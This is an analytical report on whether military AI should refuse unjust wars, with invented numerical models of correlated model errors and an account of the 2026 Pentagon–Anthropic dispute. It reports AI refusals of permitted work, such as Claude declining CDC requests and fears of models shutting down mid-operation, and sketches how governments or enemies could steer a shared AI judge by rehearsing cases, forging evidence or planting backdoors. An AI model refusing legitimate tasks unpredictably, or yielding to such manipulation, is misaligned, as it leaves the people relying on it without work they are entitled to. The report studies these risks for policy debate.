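Now suppose that no unit can fight without an AI system to plan its operations. Every unit runs the same model on the same evidence, so every unit gets the same verdict. The model refuses 90% of unjust wars and 1% of just ones. These figures are also invented, and they are much better than the published tests would support. Over the 100 ordered wars, the model stops an average of 54 unjust wars and 0.4 just ones. Deference is then better only if 0.4L is greater than 54U, meaning that losing a just war is more than 135 times as bad as fighting an unjust one.

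That is hard to believe of wars in general, but easier to believe of visible invasions. If only 5% of orders to resist such invasions are unjust, then out of 100 wars the model rightly stops 4.5 and wrongly leaves the country undefended in 0.95. Deference is then better if L is more than about 4.7 times U. Conquest by a brutal enemy could easily be five times as bad as resisting a justified intervention, although that resistance can also be terrible if it lets a government continue a massacre.

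The soldiers would have defended the country in all 95 just cases, even though each of them is twice as likely as the model to refuse a just war. Only some soldiers wrongly refuse in any one case, so the army can still fight. When the model wrongly refuses, every unit refuses, because they all rely on copies of it.

Two changes happened at once in this example, because the judge became more accurate and every unit began to rely on it. The table separates them for the original 100 wars:

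| Who judges | Unjust wars stopped (of 60) | Just wars stopped (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent soldiers | 0 | 0 |
| One judge with a soldier's accuracy, copied | 9 | 0.8 |
| One more accurate judge, copied | 54 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 independent judges with the higher accuracy | 60 | 0 |

Giving every unit a copy of the same judge, with no gain in accuracy, stops nine unjust wars and loses 0.8 just ones. The copies refuse together, so their refusal is decisive whether it is right or wrong. Knowing that an AI system is more accurate than a soldier is therefore not enough to choose a policy for it. We also need to know how many units share its mistakes and how bad it would be to lose the wars it wrongly refuses.

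The force may sometimes be able to fight without the model. If it could do so half the time, in just and unjust wars alike, the model would stop 27 unjust wars and 0.2 just ones. The break-even ratio would still be 135, because the backup would halve both numbers. The ratio would change only if people were more likely to use the backup in just wars than in unjust ones.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values that the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and it discusses a related danger. People trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' work. The document therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires. This passage is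 about illegitimate power more than foreign wars, but in either case copies of Claude could do the work of 10,000 soldiers without making 10,000 separate judgments about whether to obey.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The last row of the table illustrates a result that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the votes are independent. Condorcet showed that as the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

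The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, which may mislead over a few tosses but almost never do over a long series.

The invented soldiers don't meet the theorem's competence requirement. Each one judges 98% of just wars correctly but only 15% of unjust ones, or about 48 wars in every 100. A majority of 10,000 such soldiers would approve every war and be right only 40 times in 100, so adding soldiers to the vote makes it less accurate.

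A minority of soldiers can be enough to stop a force, however. If the force could not fight once 10% of its soldiers refused, the same soldiers would stop all 60 unjust wars, because about 1,500 would refuse each one. They would still fight all 40 just wars, because only about 200 would refuse each. Large numbers of independent judges stop almost all unjust wars and almost no just ones whenever the share of refusals needed to stop the force lies between their refusal rates for just and unjust wars. In the first example, the share needed was 30%, which is above both rates.

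Copies of one AI judge are not independent. The judge is right more than half the time about both just and unjust wars, so the majority of 10,000 independent judges with its accuracy would hardly ever be wrong. But 10,000 copies that receive the same evidence and respond in the same way will all give the same verdict, which is as likely to be wrong as a single copy's.

Real copies are not perfectly identical, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much difference this makes. They had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an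 effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more does little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Markets of up to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. Training one model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones also raised the correlation between its copies from 0.56 to 0.80, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. Running the models with more randomness lowered the correlation, but too much randomness made them less accurate.

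A little random variation between copies may not protect the force either. Suppose that in one just war in 70, each copy has a 70% chance of refusing, and that no copy refuses in any other just war. A copy still refuses 1% of just wars on average, and the correlation between copies' errors is still about 0.7. But in that one war in 70, about 7,000 units refuse, far more than the 3,000 needed to stop the force, so the force loses one just war in 70 instead of one in 100.

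### When the soldiers hear the same propaganda

The comparison so far has overstated how independent soldiers' judgments are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. Soldiers in one army hear the same speeches and watch much the same news. Most of the American troops in the Zogby poll, for example, gave the same false account of their mission.

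Suppose that in four unjust wars out of five, the government's story remains credible and only 6% of soldiers refuse to fight. In the other one, the story is discredited, perhaps because someone leaks documents, and 51% refuse. The average soldier still refuses 15% of unjust wars. Suppose also that in one just war out of 25, a false rumour spreads through the ranks and 38% refuse, while in the other 24 only 0.5% do. The average soldier still refuses 2% of just wars.

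Each soldier is as accurate as before, but the army now stops 12 of the 60 unjust wars and loses 1.6 of the 40 just ones. When the soldiers judged independently, their refusals stopped no wars. Deference is now better if L is more than 7.5 times U.

On these numbers, the copied AI judge stops more unjust wars than the soldiers do (54) and fewer just ones (0.4). Correlated errors are therefore a weak reason to prefer human soldiers in general. The soldiers' remaining advantage is that their errors are probably less correlated than those of copies, at least when some soldiers have other sources of information.

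Even a huge army cannot correct for misleading evidence by voting if all its soldiers rely on that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the jury theorem in which the voters' shared circumstances are sometimes misleading. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that those circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they are neutral. For example, if the public evidence misleads in one war out of five and otherwise points towards the truth, a very large group will be wrong in about one war out of five.

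### Do different models make different mistakes?

A force could buy models from several companies so that one model's mistake would not affect every unit. This helps only if the models tend to be wrong about different wars.

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a field of one crop that a single disease can destroy. Much of their work starts from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. In some cases, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if they ranked candidates themselves. When they share a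 ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, even though a fresh ranking might have put someone better first.

Military units do not compete for the same candidates, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in the kind of market it models. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's general point, that a tool can improve every decision taken separately and still make the decisions worse as a whole, does apply to an army.

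In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

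Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. An army that asked 20 models about the same war might likewise get far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

Better models may make this problem worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models, including each company's more advanced ones, also shared errors with another kind of AI judge.

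In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A commander should therefore not treat a unanimous panel of models as nearly infallible.

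Choosing models from different families helped little in this test, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Ten human judges did better, providing the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That estimate is rough because Kohli had to treat the human judges as interchangeable.

Begin and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between different models (0.40) than between copies of the same model (0.68). In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), newer models from two providers scored the same company calls and still disagreed substantially, with a correlation of only 0.61 on one measure. This disagreement shows that the choice of model matters, but not that the models' errors are independent.

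None of these studies asked models to judge wars. Models that learned about a conflict from the same news reports might share more errors than they do on general questions. Models from rival countries might share fewer, though some of their disagreements could come from bias toward different governments.

### Two models in one force

Suppose the force uses two models, each as accurate as the single judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two judges err together:

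chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Each model wrongly refuses 1% of just wars. If their errors were independent, both would refuse the same just war only once in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.4, close to what Kohli and Begin and colleagues measured between models, both refuse about once in 250.

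The benefit also depends on how the force uses the two models. If each model runs half the units, a refusal by either one removes 5,000 of them, which is more than enough to stop the force. If every unit carries both models and can fight with either, the force stops only when both refuse.

| Arrangement | Unjust wars stopped (of 60) | Just wars stopped (of 40) | Deference is better if L/U is above |
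|---|---|---|---|
| One model everywhere | 54 | 0.4 | 135 |
| Two models, either can stop the force | 57.2 | 0.64 | 90 |
| Two models, both must refuse | 50.8 | 0.16 | 313 |

Splitting the units between two suppliers would make the force less reliable in just wars, because either model could wrongly stop it. Putting both models in every unit cuts the number of just wars lost by more than half, but it also means fighting about three more unjust wars. For visible invasions, where losing a just war is the greater worry, the second arrangement looks better.

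Gorbett and colleagues are sceptical about mixing model families. They tested whether pairs of models accepted the same false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, pairs from different families shared errors slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

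The benefit was small partly because these models made many mistakes, so their errors would often have coincided even if they had been independent. Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If two judges each wrongly refuse 1% of just wars, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of just wars that both refuse from about 0.37% to 0.27%, or by about a quarter. Mixing model families could therefore help more with very accurate judges, provided that the added model is as accurate as the first.

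Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake.

An army could adapt this check to disputed wars by asking two models whether country A's war against country B is just, and then asking separately whether B's war against A is just. If Vitoria and McMahan are right that no war is just on both sides, two models that both answer yes to both questions have made the same mistake. But the check would miss the most dangerous shared error, in which both models consistently support the aggressor and condemn the defender.

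### When someone can influence the judge

The judge's error rates, which this report has so far treated as fixed, could change if governments or their enemies influence its verdicts. Each side gains from particular verdicts, and a single judge is an attractive target because changing its verdict changes what every unit does.

A government that wants to fight can choose the evidence it shows to the judge. It may also be able to rehearse its case on a private copy of the model. Suppose officials rewrite their case for an unjust war up to 20 times, and each version has an independent 10% chance of winning approval. At least one version will succeed about 88% of the time, so the judge would stop only about 12% of unjust wars. That is fewer than the 15% that a single soldier recognises, even though an ordinary test would still find that the judge recognises 90%.

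The officials' attempts may not be fully independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone who applies to several organisations using similar models may have closer to one chance than many. Likewise, if rewording the case seldom changed the model's answer, 20 attempts would be little better than one. In this respect, a model that repeats its verdicts is safer than one that varies. But an army could not assume its model would be this consistent, since GPT-6 Astra's behaviour changed sharply in Vals AI's test when the testers described the task differently.

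Officials can mislead soldiers too, but they cannot easily show 10,000 soldiers 19 failed versions of a story and then make them forget. Some soldiers would also talk to reporters.

An enemy, by contrast, gains if the defenders' judge refuses, so it could forge evidence that the defending government is massacring civilians or secretly planning an attack. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may be the target of deception designed to trigger harmful interventions, that it may be unable to detect this from within one conversation, and that its errors can be duplicated across conversations. Partly for these reasons, they want Claude to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour.

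Suppose an invader has a 5% chance of fooling the judge into refusing a just defence that it would otherwise have supported. The judge's rate of wrongful refusal then rises from 1% to about 6%. Over 100 visible invasions, it now leaves the country undefended in about 5.7 just wars and still stops 4.5 unjust ones. Deference is now better if L is more than about 0.8 times U, whereas before L had to be more than 4.7 times U. Someone who thought the two results were equally bad should then prefer a force that always obeys in an invasion.

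To stop the 10,000 independent soldiers, the same enemy would have to persuade about 2,800 more of them to refuse. A successful rumour might do that, but a campaign that large would be hard to hide, and the government would have time to answer it.

The 5% figure may be too low, because the enemy chooses when to attack. An enemy that can test forged evidence on a copy of the model may wait to invade until it finds a forgery that works. A judge that wrongly refuses to fight in 1% of just wars in peacetime tests could therefore fail in most real invasions, partly because it would deter some of the invasions in which it would have worked.

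Someone with access to the model could also change it directly. Askell and Carlsmith list hidden loyalties and backdoors, meaning secret ways to control a system, among the illegitimate ways to gain power through AI. A government could use one to make the judge approve every war, and an enemy could use one to make it refuse. Either change would reach every unit that installed the altered version, whereas someone bribing or threatening soldiers has to do it one by one.

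### The same model on both sides

Two opposing countries might rely on the same commercial model. Suppose one is the aggressor, the other has a just cause, and the model's error rates are still 90% and 1%. If the model judges both sides correctly, the aggressor's force refuses to attack, the defender's force stands ready, and the war never starts.

The worst outcome is that the aggressor's force fights and the defender's refuses. If the two countries use separate judges with independent errors, this happens in 0.1% of cases, which is 10% multiplied by 1%. If they share a judge, one misunderstanding about who is in the right can cause both errors at once. As Gorbett and colleagues explain, the chance that two judges err together cannot exceed the smaller of their error rates, which here is 1%. The table compares independent errors with that extreme:

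| Who is willing to fight | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the just side | 89.1% | 90% |
| Both sides | 9.9% | 9% |
| Neither side | 0.9% | 0% |
| Only the unjust side | 0.1% | 1% |

The defender's force wrongly refuses 1% of the time in both columns. When errors are independent, nine in ten of those refusals do little harm, because the aggressor's force refuses too. When errors overlap as much as possible, all of those refusals leave the defender facing an army willing to attack. Sharing a judge can therefore make the same error rate up to ten times as dangerous.

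Each government would probably give its own copy of the model a different account of the dispute. If each copy tended to accept its own government's account, both forces would fight. A shared model would do more good if both governments let their copies examine the same evidence, but a government planning an unjust war has little reason to agree to that.

The aggressor can also use its own copy to learn how the defender's judge is likely to respond. Without breaking into the defender's network, it can look for evidence that would get its own attack approved and for forgeries that would make the defender's force refuse to fight. A country that expects to be invaded therefore has good reason not to depend on a model that its likely attacker can buy.

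## What rules for refusal are being tried for military AI?

In early 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the AI model Claude from its systems because Anthropic, which makes Claude, would not allow every lawful use of it. The two sides disagreed about how much harm a refusal at the wrong moment could do, how much harm an unreliable model could do if nobody refused, and who should weigh those risks, not about whether any war was just.

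### All lawful uses, with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

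On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the same demand to all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in each. By late February, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted such terms for unclassified work. xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. The Pentagon kept one limit of its own, a policy that a human takes part in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons.

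Anthropic excluded lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also excluded surveillance, arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection.

Both exclusions restricted kinds of use, whether or not a war was just. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, both of which an army can use in an unjust war. The ban on autonomous weapons applied even in just wars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to particular military operations. Anthropic was therefore practising general deference about which wars to support, much like the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

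The ban on autonomous weapons addresses a different mistake, killing the wrong people in a war that may be just. In an invented example, an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 3% of its strikes and a human-controlled weapon does so in 1%. Over 1,000 strikes, the ban would prevent 20 wrongful attacks, whichever side uses the weapon. For the just side, those 20 attacks have to be weighed against the deaths that occur because human operators react more slowly.

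### The missile question

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Slowness would matter a great deal in such a case.

People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a slightly different version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting took place in January instead of December, and a defence official summarised the answer as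 an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called.

Michael repeated the accusation in a declaration to the court. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the exclusions. The public record does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic offered a written exception for missile defence and someone also suggested a phone call for emergencies the contract had not foreseen.

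If a company must approve each exception, it could cause a disastrous wrongful refusal by answering the phone too late. A written exception for missile defence avoids that risk and usually does little harm, because shooting down a missile aimed at a city usually protects people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, even if their government is fighting an unjust war. The cost of wrongful participation, W, is therefore close to zero or even negative, while the cost of wrongful refusal, R, could be thousands of deaths.

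Of the military uses the two sides discussed, missile defence is the easiest to justify exempting, but it still carries risks. An automated system could mistake an airliner for a missile, and an aggressor with good missile defences can attack others with less fear of retaliation.

A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception." The objection has some merit because nobody can list every emergency in advance. But it applies equally to the Pentagon's own rule on nuclear weapons, which also limits what a commander can do in an emergency. Armed forces accept some rules that could fail in a rare case because those rules prevent worse mistakes in other cases.

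### A security risk, according to one court

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law he said could force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

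Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also noted that the Pentagon had always been free to choose another supplier.

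According to Lin's ruling, the two exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, alter a deployed model, or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested every new version before anyone used it in operations. Michael had at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a mission, but by the end of the case the government was relying on the risk that the company would tamper with a future version.

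On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a supplier can be a risk under that law without any bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

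The majority was mainly worried about wrongful refusal. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh this risk against others.

A model can refuse at a bad moment. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. This risk remains even if a company accepts "all lawful uses", because that changes what the company permits without changing how the model responds to an unfamiliar request. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Vals AI's targeting test, describing the same task differently was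 enough to reverse GPT-6 Astra's usual response. A commander would learn more about the chance of a wrongful refusal from such tests than from the contract.

Unpredictability is also a reason to worry about wrongful participation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said there was a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges treated this as support for the Pentagon's label. It supports Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons at least as well, because an unpredictable model may fire unexpectedly as well as stop.

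The appeals court's decision kept the label on Anthropic in force despite Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

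### What happened when the Pentagon changed suppliers

Hegseth's two threats rested on opposite assumptions. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, whereas the label implied that the military should do without the company. Anthropic's refusal might have done serious harm in a just war if nobody could replace Claude, but it did very little harm to the country's defence if other companies could do the same work.

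The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic almost immediately, but removing Claude was slower. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But Claude had been one of the only models available for classified work, and the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove it. In April, Anthropic was briefing officials on a more powerful model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

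The chance of replacement, s in the earlier formula, therefore depends on how much warning the military has. It may be close to 100% over six months and close to zero in the first hour of a missile attack. Anthropic refused at the contract stage and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so its refusal was about as harmless to the country's defence as a refusal can be.

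Anthropic's refusal was also unlikely to prevent the uses it objected to, because rival companies had accepted terms that allow those uses whenever they are lawful. (The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons.) When a military has plenty of time to find another supplier, one company's refusal can't make it lose a just war or stop it from fighting an unjust one. The refusal did keep Anthropic from taking part in the uses it opposed, and it started a public argument that might yet change the law.

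Several suppliers refusing together would have more effect than one refusing alone. Suppose that any of four companies can do a job and that each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. One company's refusal then prevents the job from being done only if the other three also refuse, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the government punishes the first company to refuse, and this lowers each of the others' chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all three refuse falls to 0.8%.

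The supply-chain label could have had this effect whatever its purpose. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. According to unrebutted evidence before Lin, the measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers had less reason to refuse as Anthropic had after seeing how much it stood to lose.

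### Comparing the rules

The dispute shows how a rule about kinds of use works, but an army could give an AI system many other rules. To compare them, suppose again that a whole force depends on copies of one model, which refuses 90% of unjust wars and 1% of just ones. The force receives the 100 invented orders. Of these, 25 are to resist a visible invasion, and 5% of those are unjust. If the model acts on its own verdict, it stops 54 unjust wars and loses 0.4 just ones.

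The table shows what happens under six other rules. Each rule needs further invented assumptions, explained below. The last column compares each rule with a model that acts on its own verdict. It gives the number of extra unjust wars the force fights for each just war the rule saves.

| Rule | Unjust wars stopped (of 60) | Just wars lost (of 40) | Extra unjust wars fought per just war saved |
|---|---|---|---|
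| Obey all lawful orders | 0 | 0 | 135 |
| Refuse only manifestly unlawful orders | 6 | 0.04 | 133 |
| Object and let a human decide | 27 | 0.04 | 75 |
| Refuse before an operation but not during it | 3.6 | 0.03 | 135 |
| Exempt clear self-defence | 52.9 | 0.16 | 4.7 |
| Use two different models, both of which must refuse | 50.8 | 0.16 | 14 |

All six rules reduce wrongful refusals and increase wrongful participation, but some cause far more wrongful participation than others to prevent the same number of wrongful refusals.

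The Pentagon's rule is that the model must **obey all lawful orders**. This eliminates wrongful refusals only if the model actually obeys, which a contract cannot guarantee. The rule does not keep the force out of unjust wars, because an order to fight in one is usually lawful in the country that gives it. The government also normally decides for itself what is lawful, until a court intervenes.

**Refuse only manifestly unlawful orders.** A model with this duty, which American soldiers already have, would seldom refuse to help start a war. The table assumes that one unjust war in ten begins with a plainly criminal order and that the model refuses every such order. It also assumes that in one just war in 1,000, the model mistakes a lawful order for a criminal one.

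The table understates this rule's value because it counts only whole wars, while the rule's main benefit is to prevent atrocities during the fighting, including in just wars. The rule also fits with a contract for "all lawful uses", which gives the military no right to unlawful ones. But it is hard to apply because a model may see only a small part of an operation. For example, a model ordered to mark every vehicle on a road can't tell from the order that the vehicles are carrying refugees.

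**Object and let a human decide.** Under this rule, the model states its objection and a person decides whether to go ahead. If the person upholds a share u of the model's correct objections and a share v of its mistaken ones, the rates at which the force stays out of unjust and just wars become

hu and fv.

The table assumes that the human reviewer upholds 50% of the model's correct refusals (u) and 10% of its wrongful ones (v). A reviewer who upheld 90% of the correct refusals would stop 48.6 unjust wars, and the figure in the last column would fall from 75 to 15.

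The result therefore depends mostly on who the reviewer is. An officer who has just given an order is likely to reject nearly every objection to it, right or wrong, so the rule would amount to obeying orders and recording the objections. A military lawyer or an official outside the chain of command would probably do better. The phone call that Michael described would have been a version of this rule with a reviewer inside the company. That is a poor choice, because a company executive may have neither the secret evidence nor any public authority to decide.

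The rule also has to cover cases in which nobody answers the model's objection in time. If the model goes ahead unless a human stops it, busy staff may not read its objections. If it waits for an answer, the delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Waiting makes sense before an invasion that has taken months to prepare, but not when a missile is incoming.

Under one rule, an AI system may **refuse before an operation but not during it**. This gives the force time to find another system, which makes a wrongful refusal much less harmful. An AI system that never stops halfway through a battle would also address the appeals court's main worry.

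But time to find a replacement is just as useful to a government starting an unjust war. The table assumes that the model would reach a third of its verdicts only after the fighting began, when it is too late to refuse, and that the military would replace it nine times out of ten. Under these assumptions, the model stops only 3.6 unjust wars. In the Anthropic dispute, too, an early refusal did the military little harm and probably changed little.

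A soldier who receives a deployment order knows which war it is for, but an AI supplier usually signs its contract before the war exists. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, months before the American operation to capture Venezuela's president and the war with Iran. At that stage a company can exclude customers or kinds of use, but not an unjust war that nobody has proposed yet. Only the model or its operator can apply this rule to a particular war, when staff first ask for help planning it.

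**Exempting clear self-defence** means that the model judges other wars but always helps to resist a visible invasion. Compared with a model that judges every war, the force stops about 1.1 fewer unjust wars and saves about 0.24 more just defences. This is the table's lowest ratio of unjust wars no longer stopped to just defences saved. The exemption also means that an invader gains nothing by forging evidence to make the defenders' model refuse.

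Governments would have a reason to apply the exemption too broadly, as they would if soldiers deferred only in defensive wars. It should therefore depend on facts the model can check without trusting the government's account of the dispute, such as missiles in the air or foreign troops across an undisputed border. It should also end when the defending force crosses that border. Even with these limits, a government that controls the sensor data could fake evidence of an invasion.

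**Using several independently built models** guards against a fault in one model and has moderate drawbacks, but it requires suppliers that are genuinely independent of each other. The figures in the table come from the earlier example of two models in every unit.

American policy reduces this variety in two ways. The label removes one family of models from the military's systems, and the "any lawful use" provision gives all the remaining suppliers the same rule. Two models from different companies may make different mistakes when they read a satellite image but still give the same answer to every lawful order, because neither company's terms allow anything else. The military would lose a second opinion about the war itself.

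An army can also combine these rules. For instance, a model could always help against a visible invasion, refuse manifestly unlawful orders at any time, and send its other objections to an outside reviewer before an operation starts. The combination would still depend on the model's ability to recognise an unjust war, which the published tests have not shown.

### Who should set the limits?

The main objection to all of these rules except obedience is that voters choose a government to decide when the country fights, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the armed forces' future belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". The same objection applies to a model that refuses on its own, because its values come from the company that trained it.

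Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier provides an essential system but keeps control over its lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what the system will do.

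Although their conclusions differ, Thayer and Lin both accept that a company may decline to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about what to call a company that sells on stated conditions. Henderson thought the law was not meant to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Commanders can plan around restrictions they know in advance, so Thayer's worry applies much more to vague restrictions than to clear ones.

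A defender of limits can reply that nobody elected soldiers either, yet their refusals have restrained governments. The law requires soldiers to refuse some orders, and governments have had to consider that soldiers might refuse others. Resistance in the ranks helped end the Vietnam War, and Major Florian Pfaff would not work on software that he thought might support the war in Iraq. An AI system that accepts every lawful task would have written Pfaff's software. If such systems take over the work of analysts, planners and eventually soldiers, a government will need the agreement of far fewer people to fight. This check on governments could disappear because armies buy better tools, without any electorate having voted to remove it.

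The reply is a strong argument for some limits on military AI, but a weaker one for letting companies choose them. When soldiers restrain a government, thousands of them have to reach the same conclusion, and each risks punishment. A company can impose one view on a whole force by training one model, and its executives may have investors or other customers in mind. A government that can punish or reward the company may also get it to change its terms, which could remove the check without the public noticing.

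Congress could set the limits by law instead. Albergotti mentions an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that it should, so that the rules do not depend on negotiations between a defence secretary and the head of a start-up. Such a law could, for example, require military AI to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, as soldiers must, and to send its other objections to an official who did not give the order. A model that refused under this law would be following rules made by elected representatives. Every supplier would have to meet the same standard, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

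A legislature might also decide to require complete obedience. That would answer the complaint about unelected executives, but it would not help the people on the other side of an unjust war, who have no vote in the country that attacks them.
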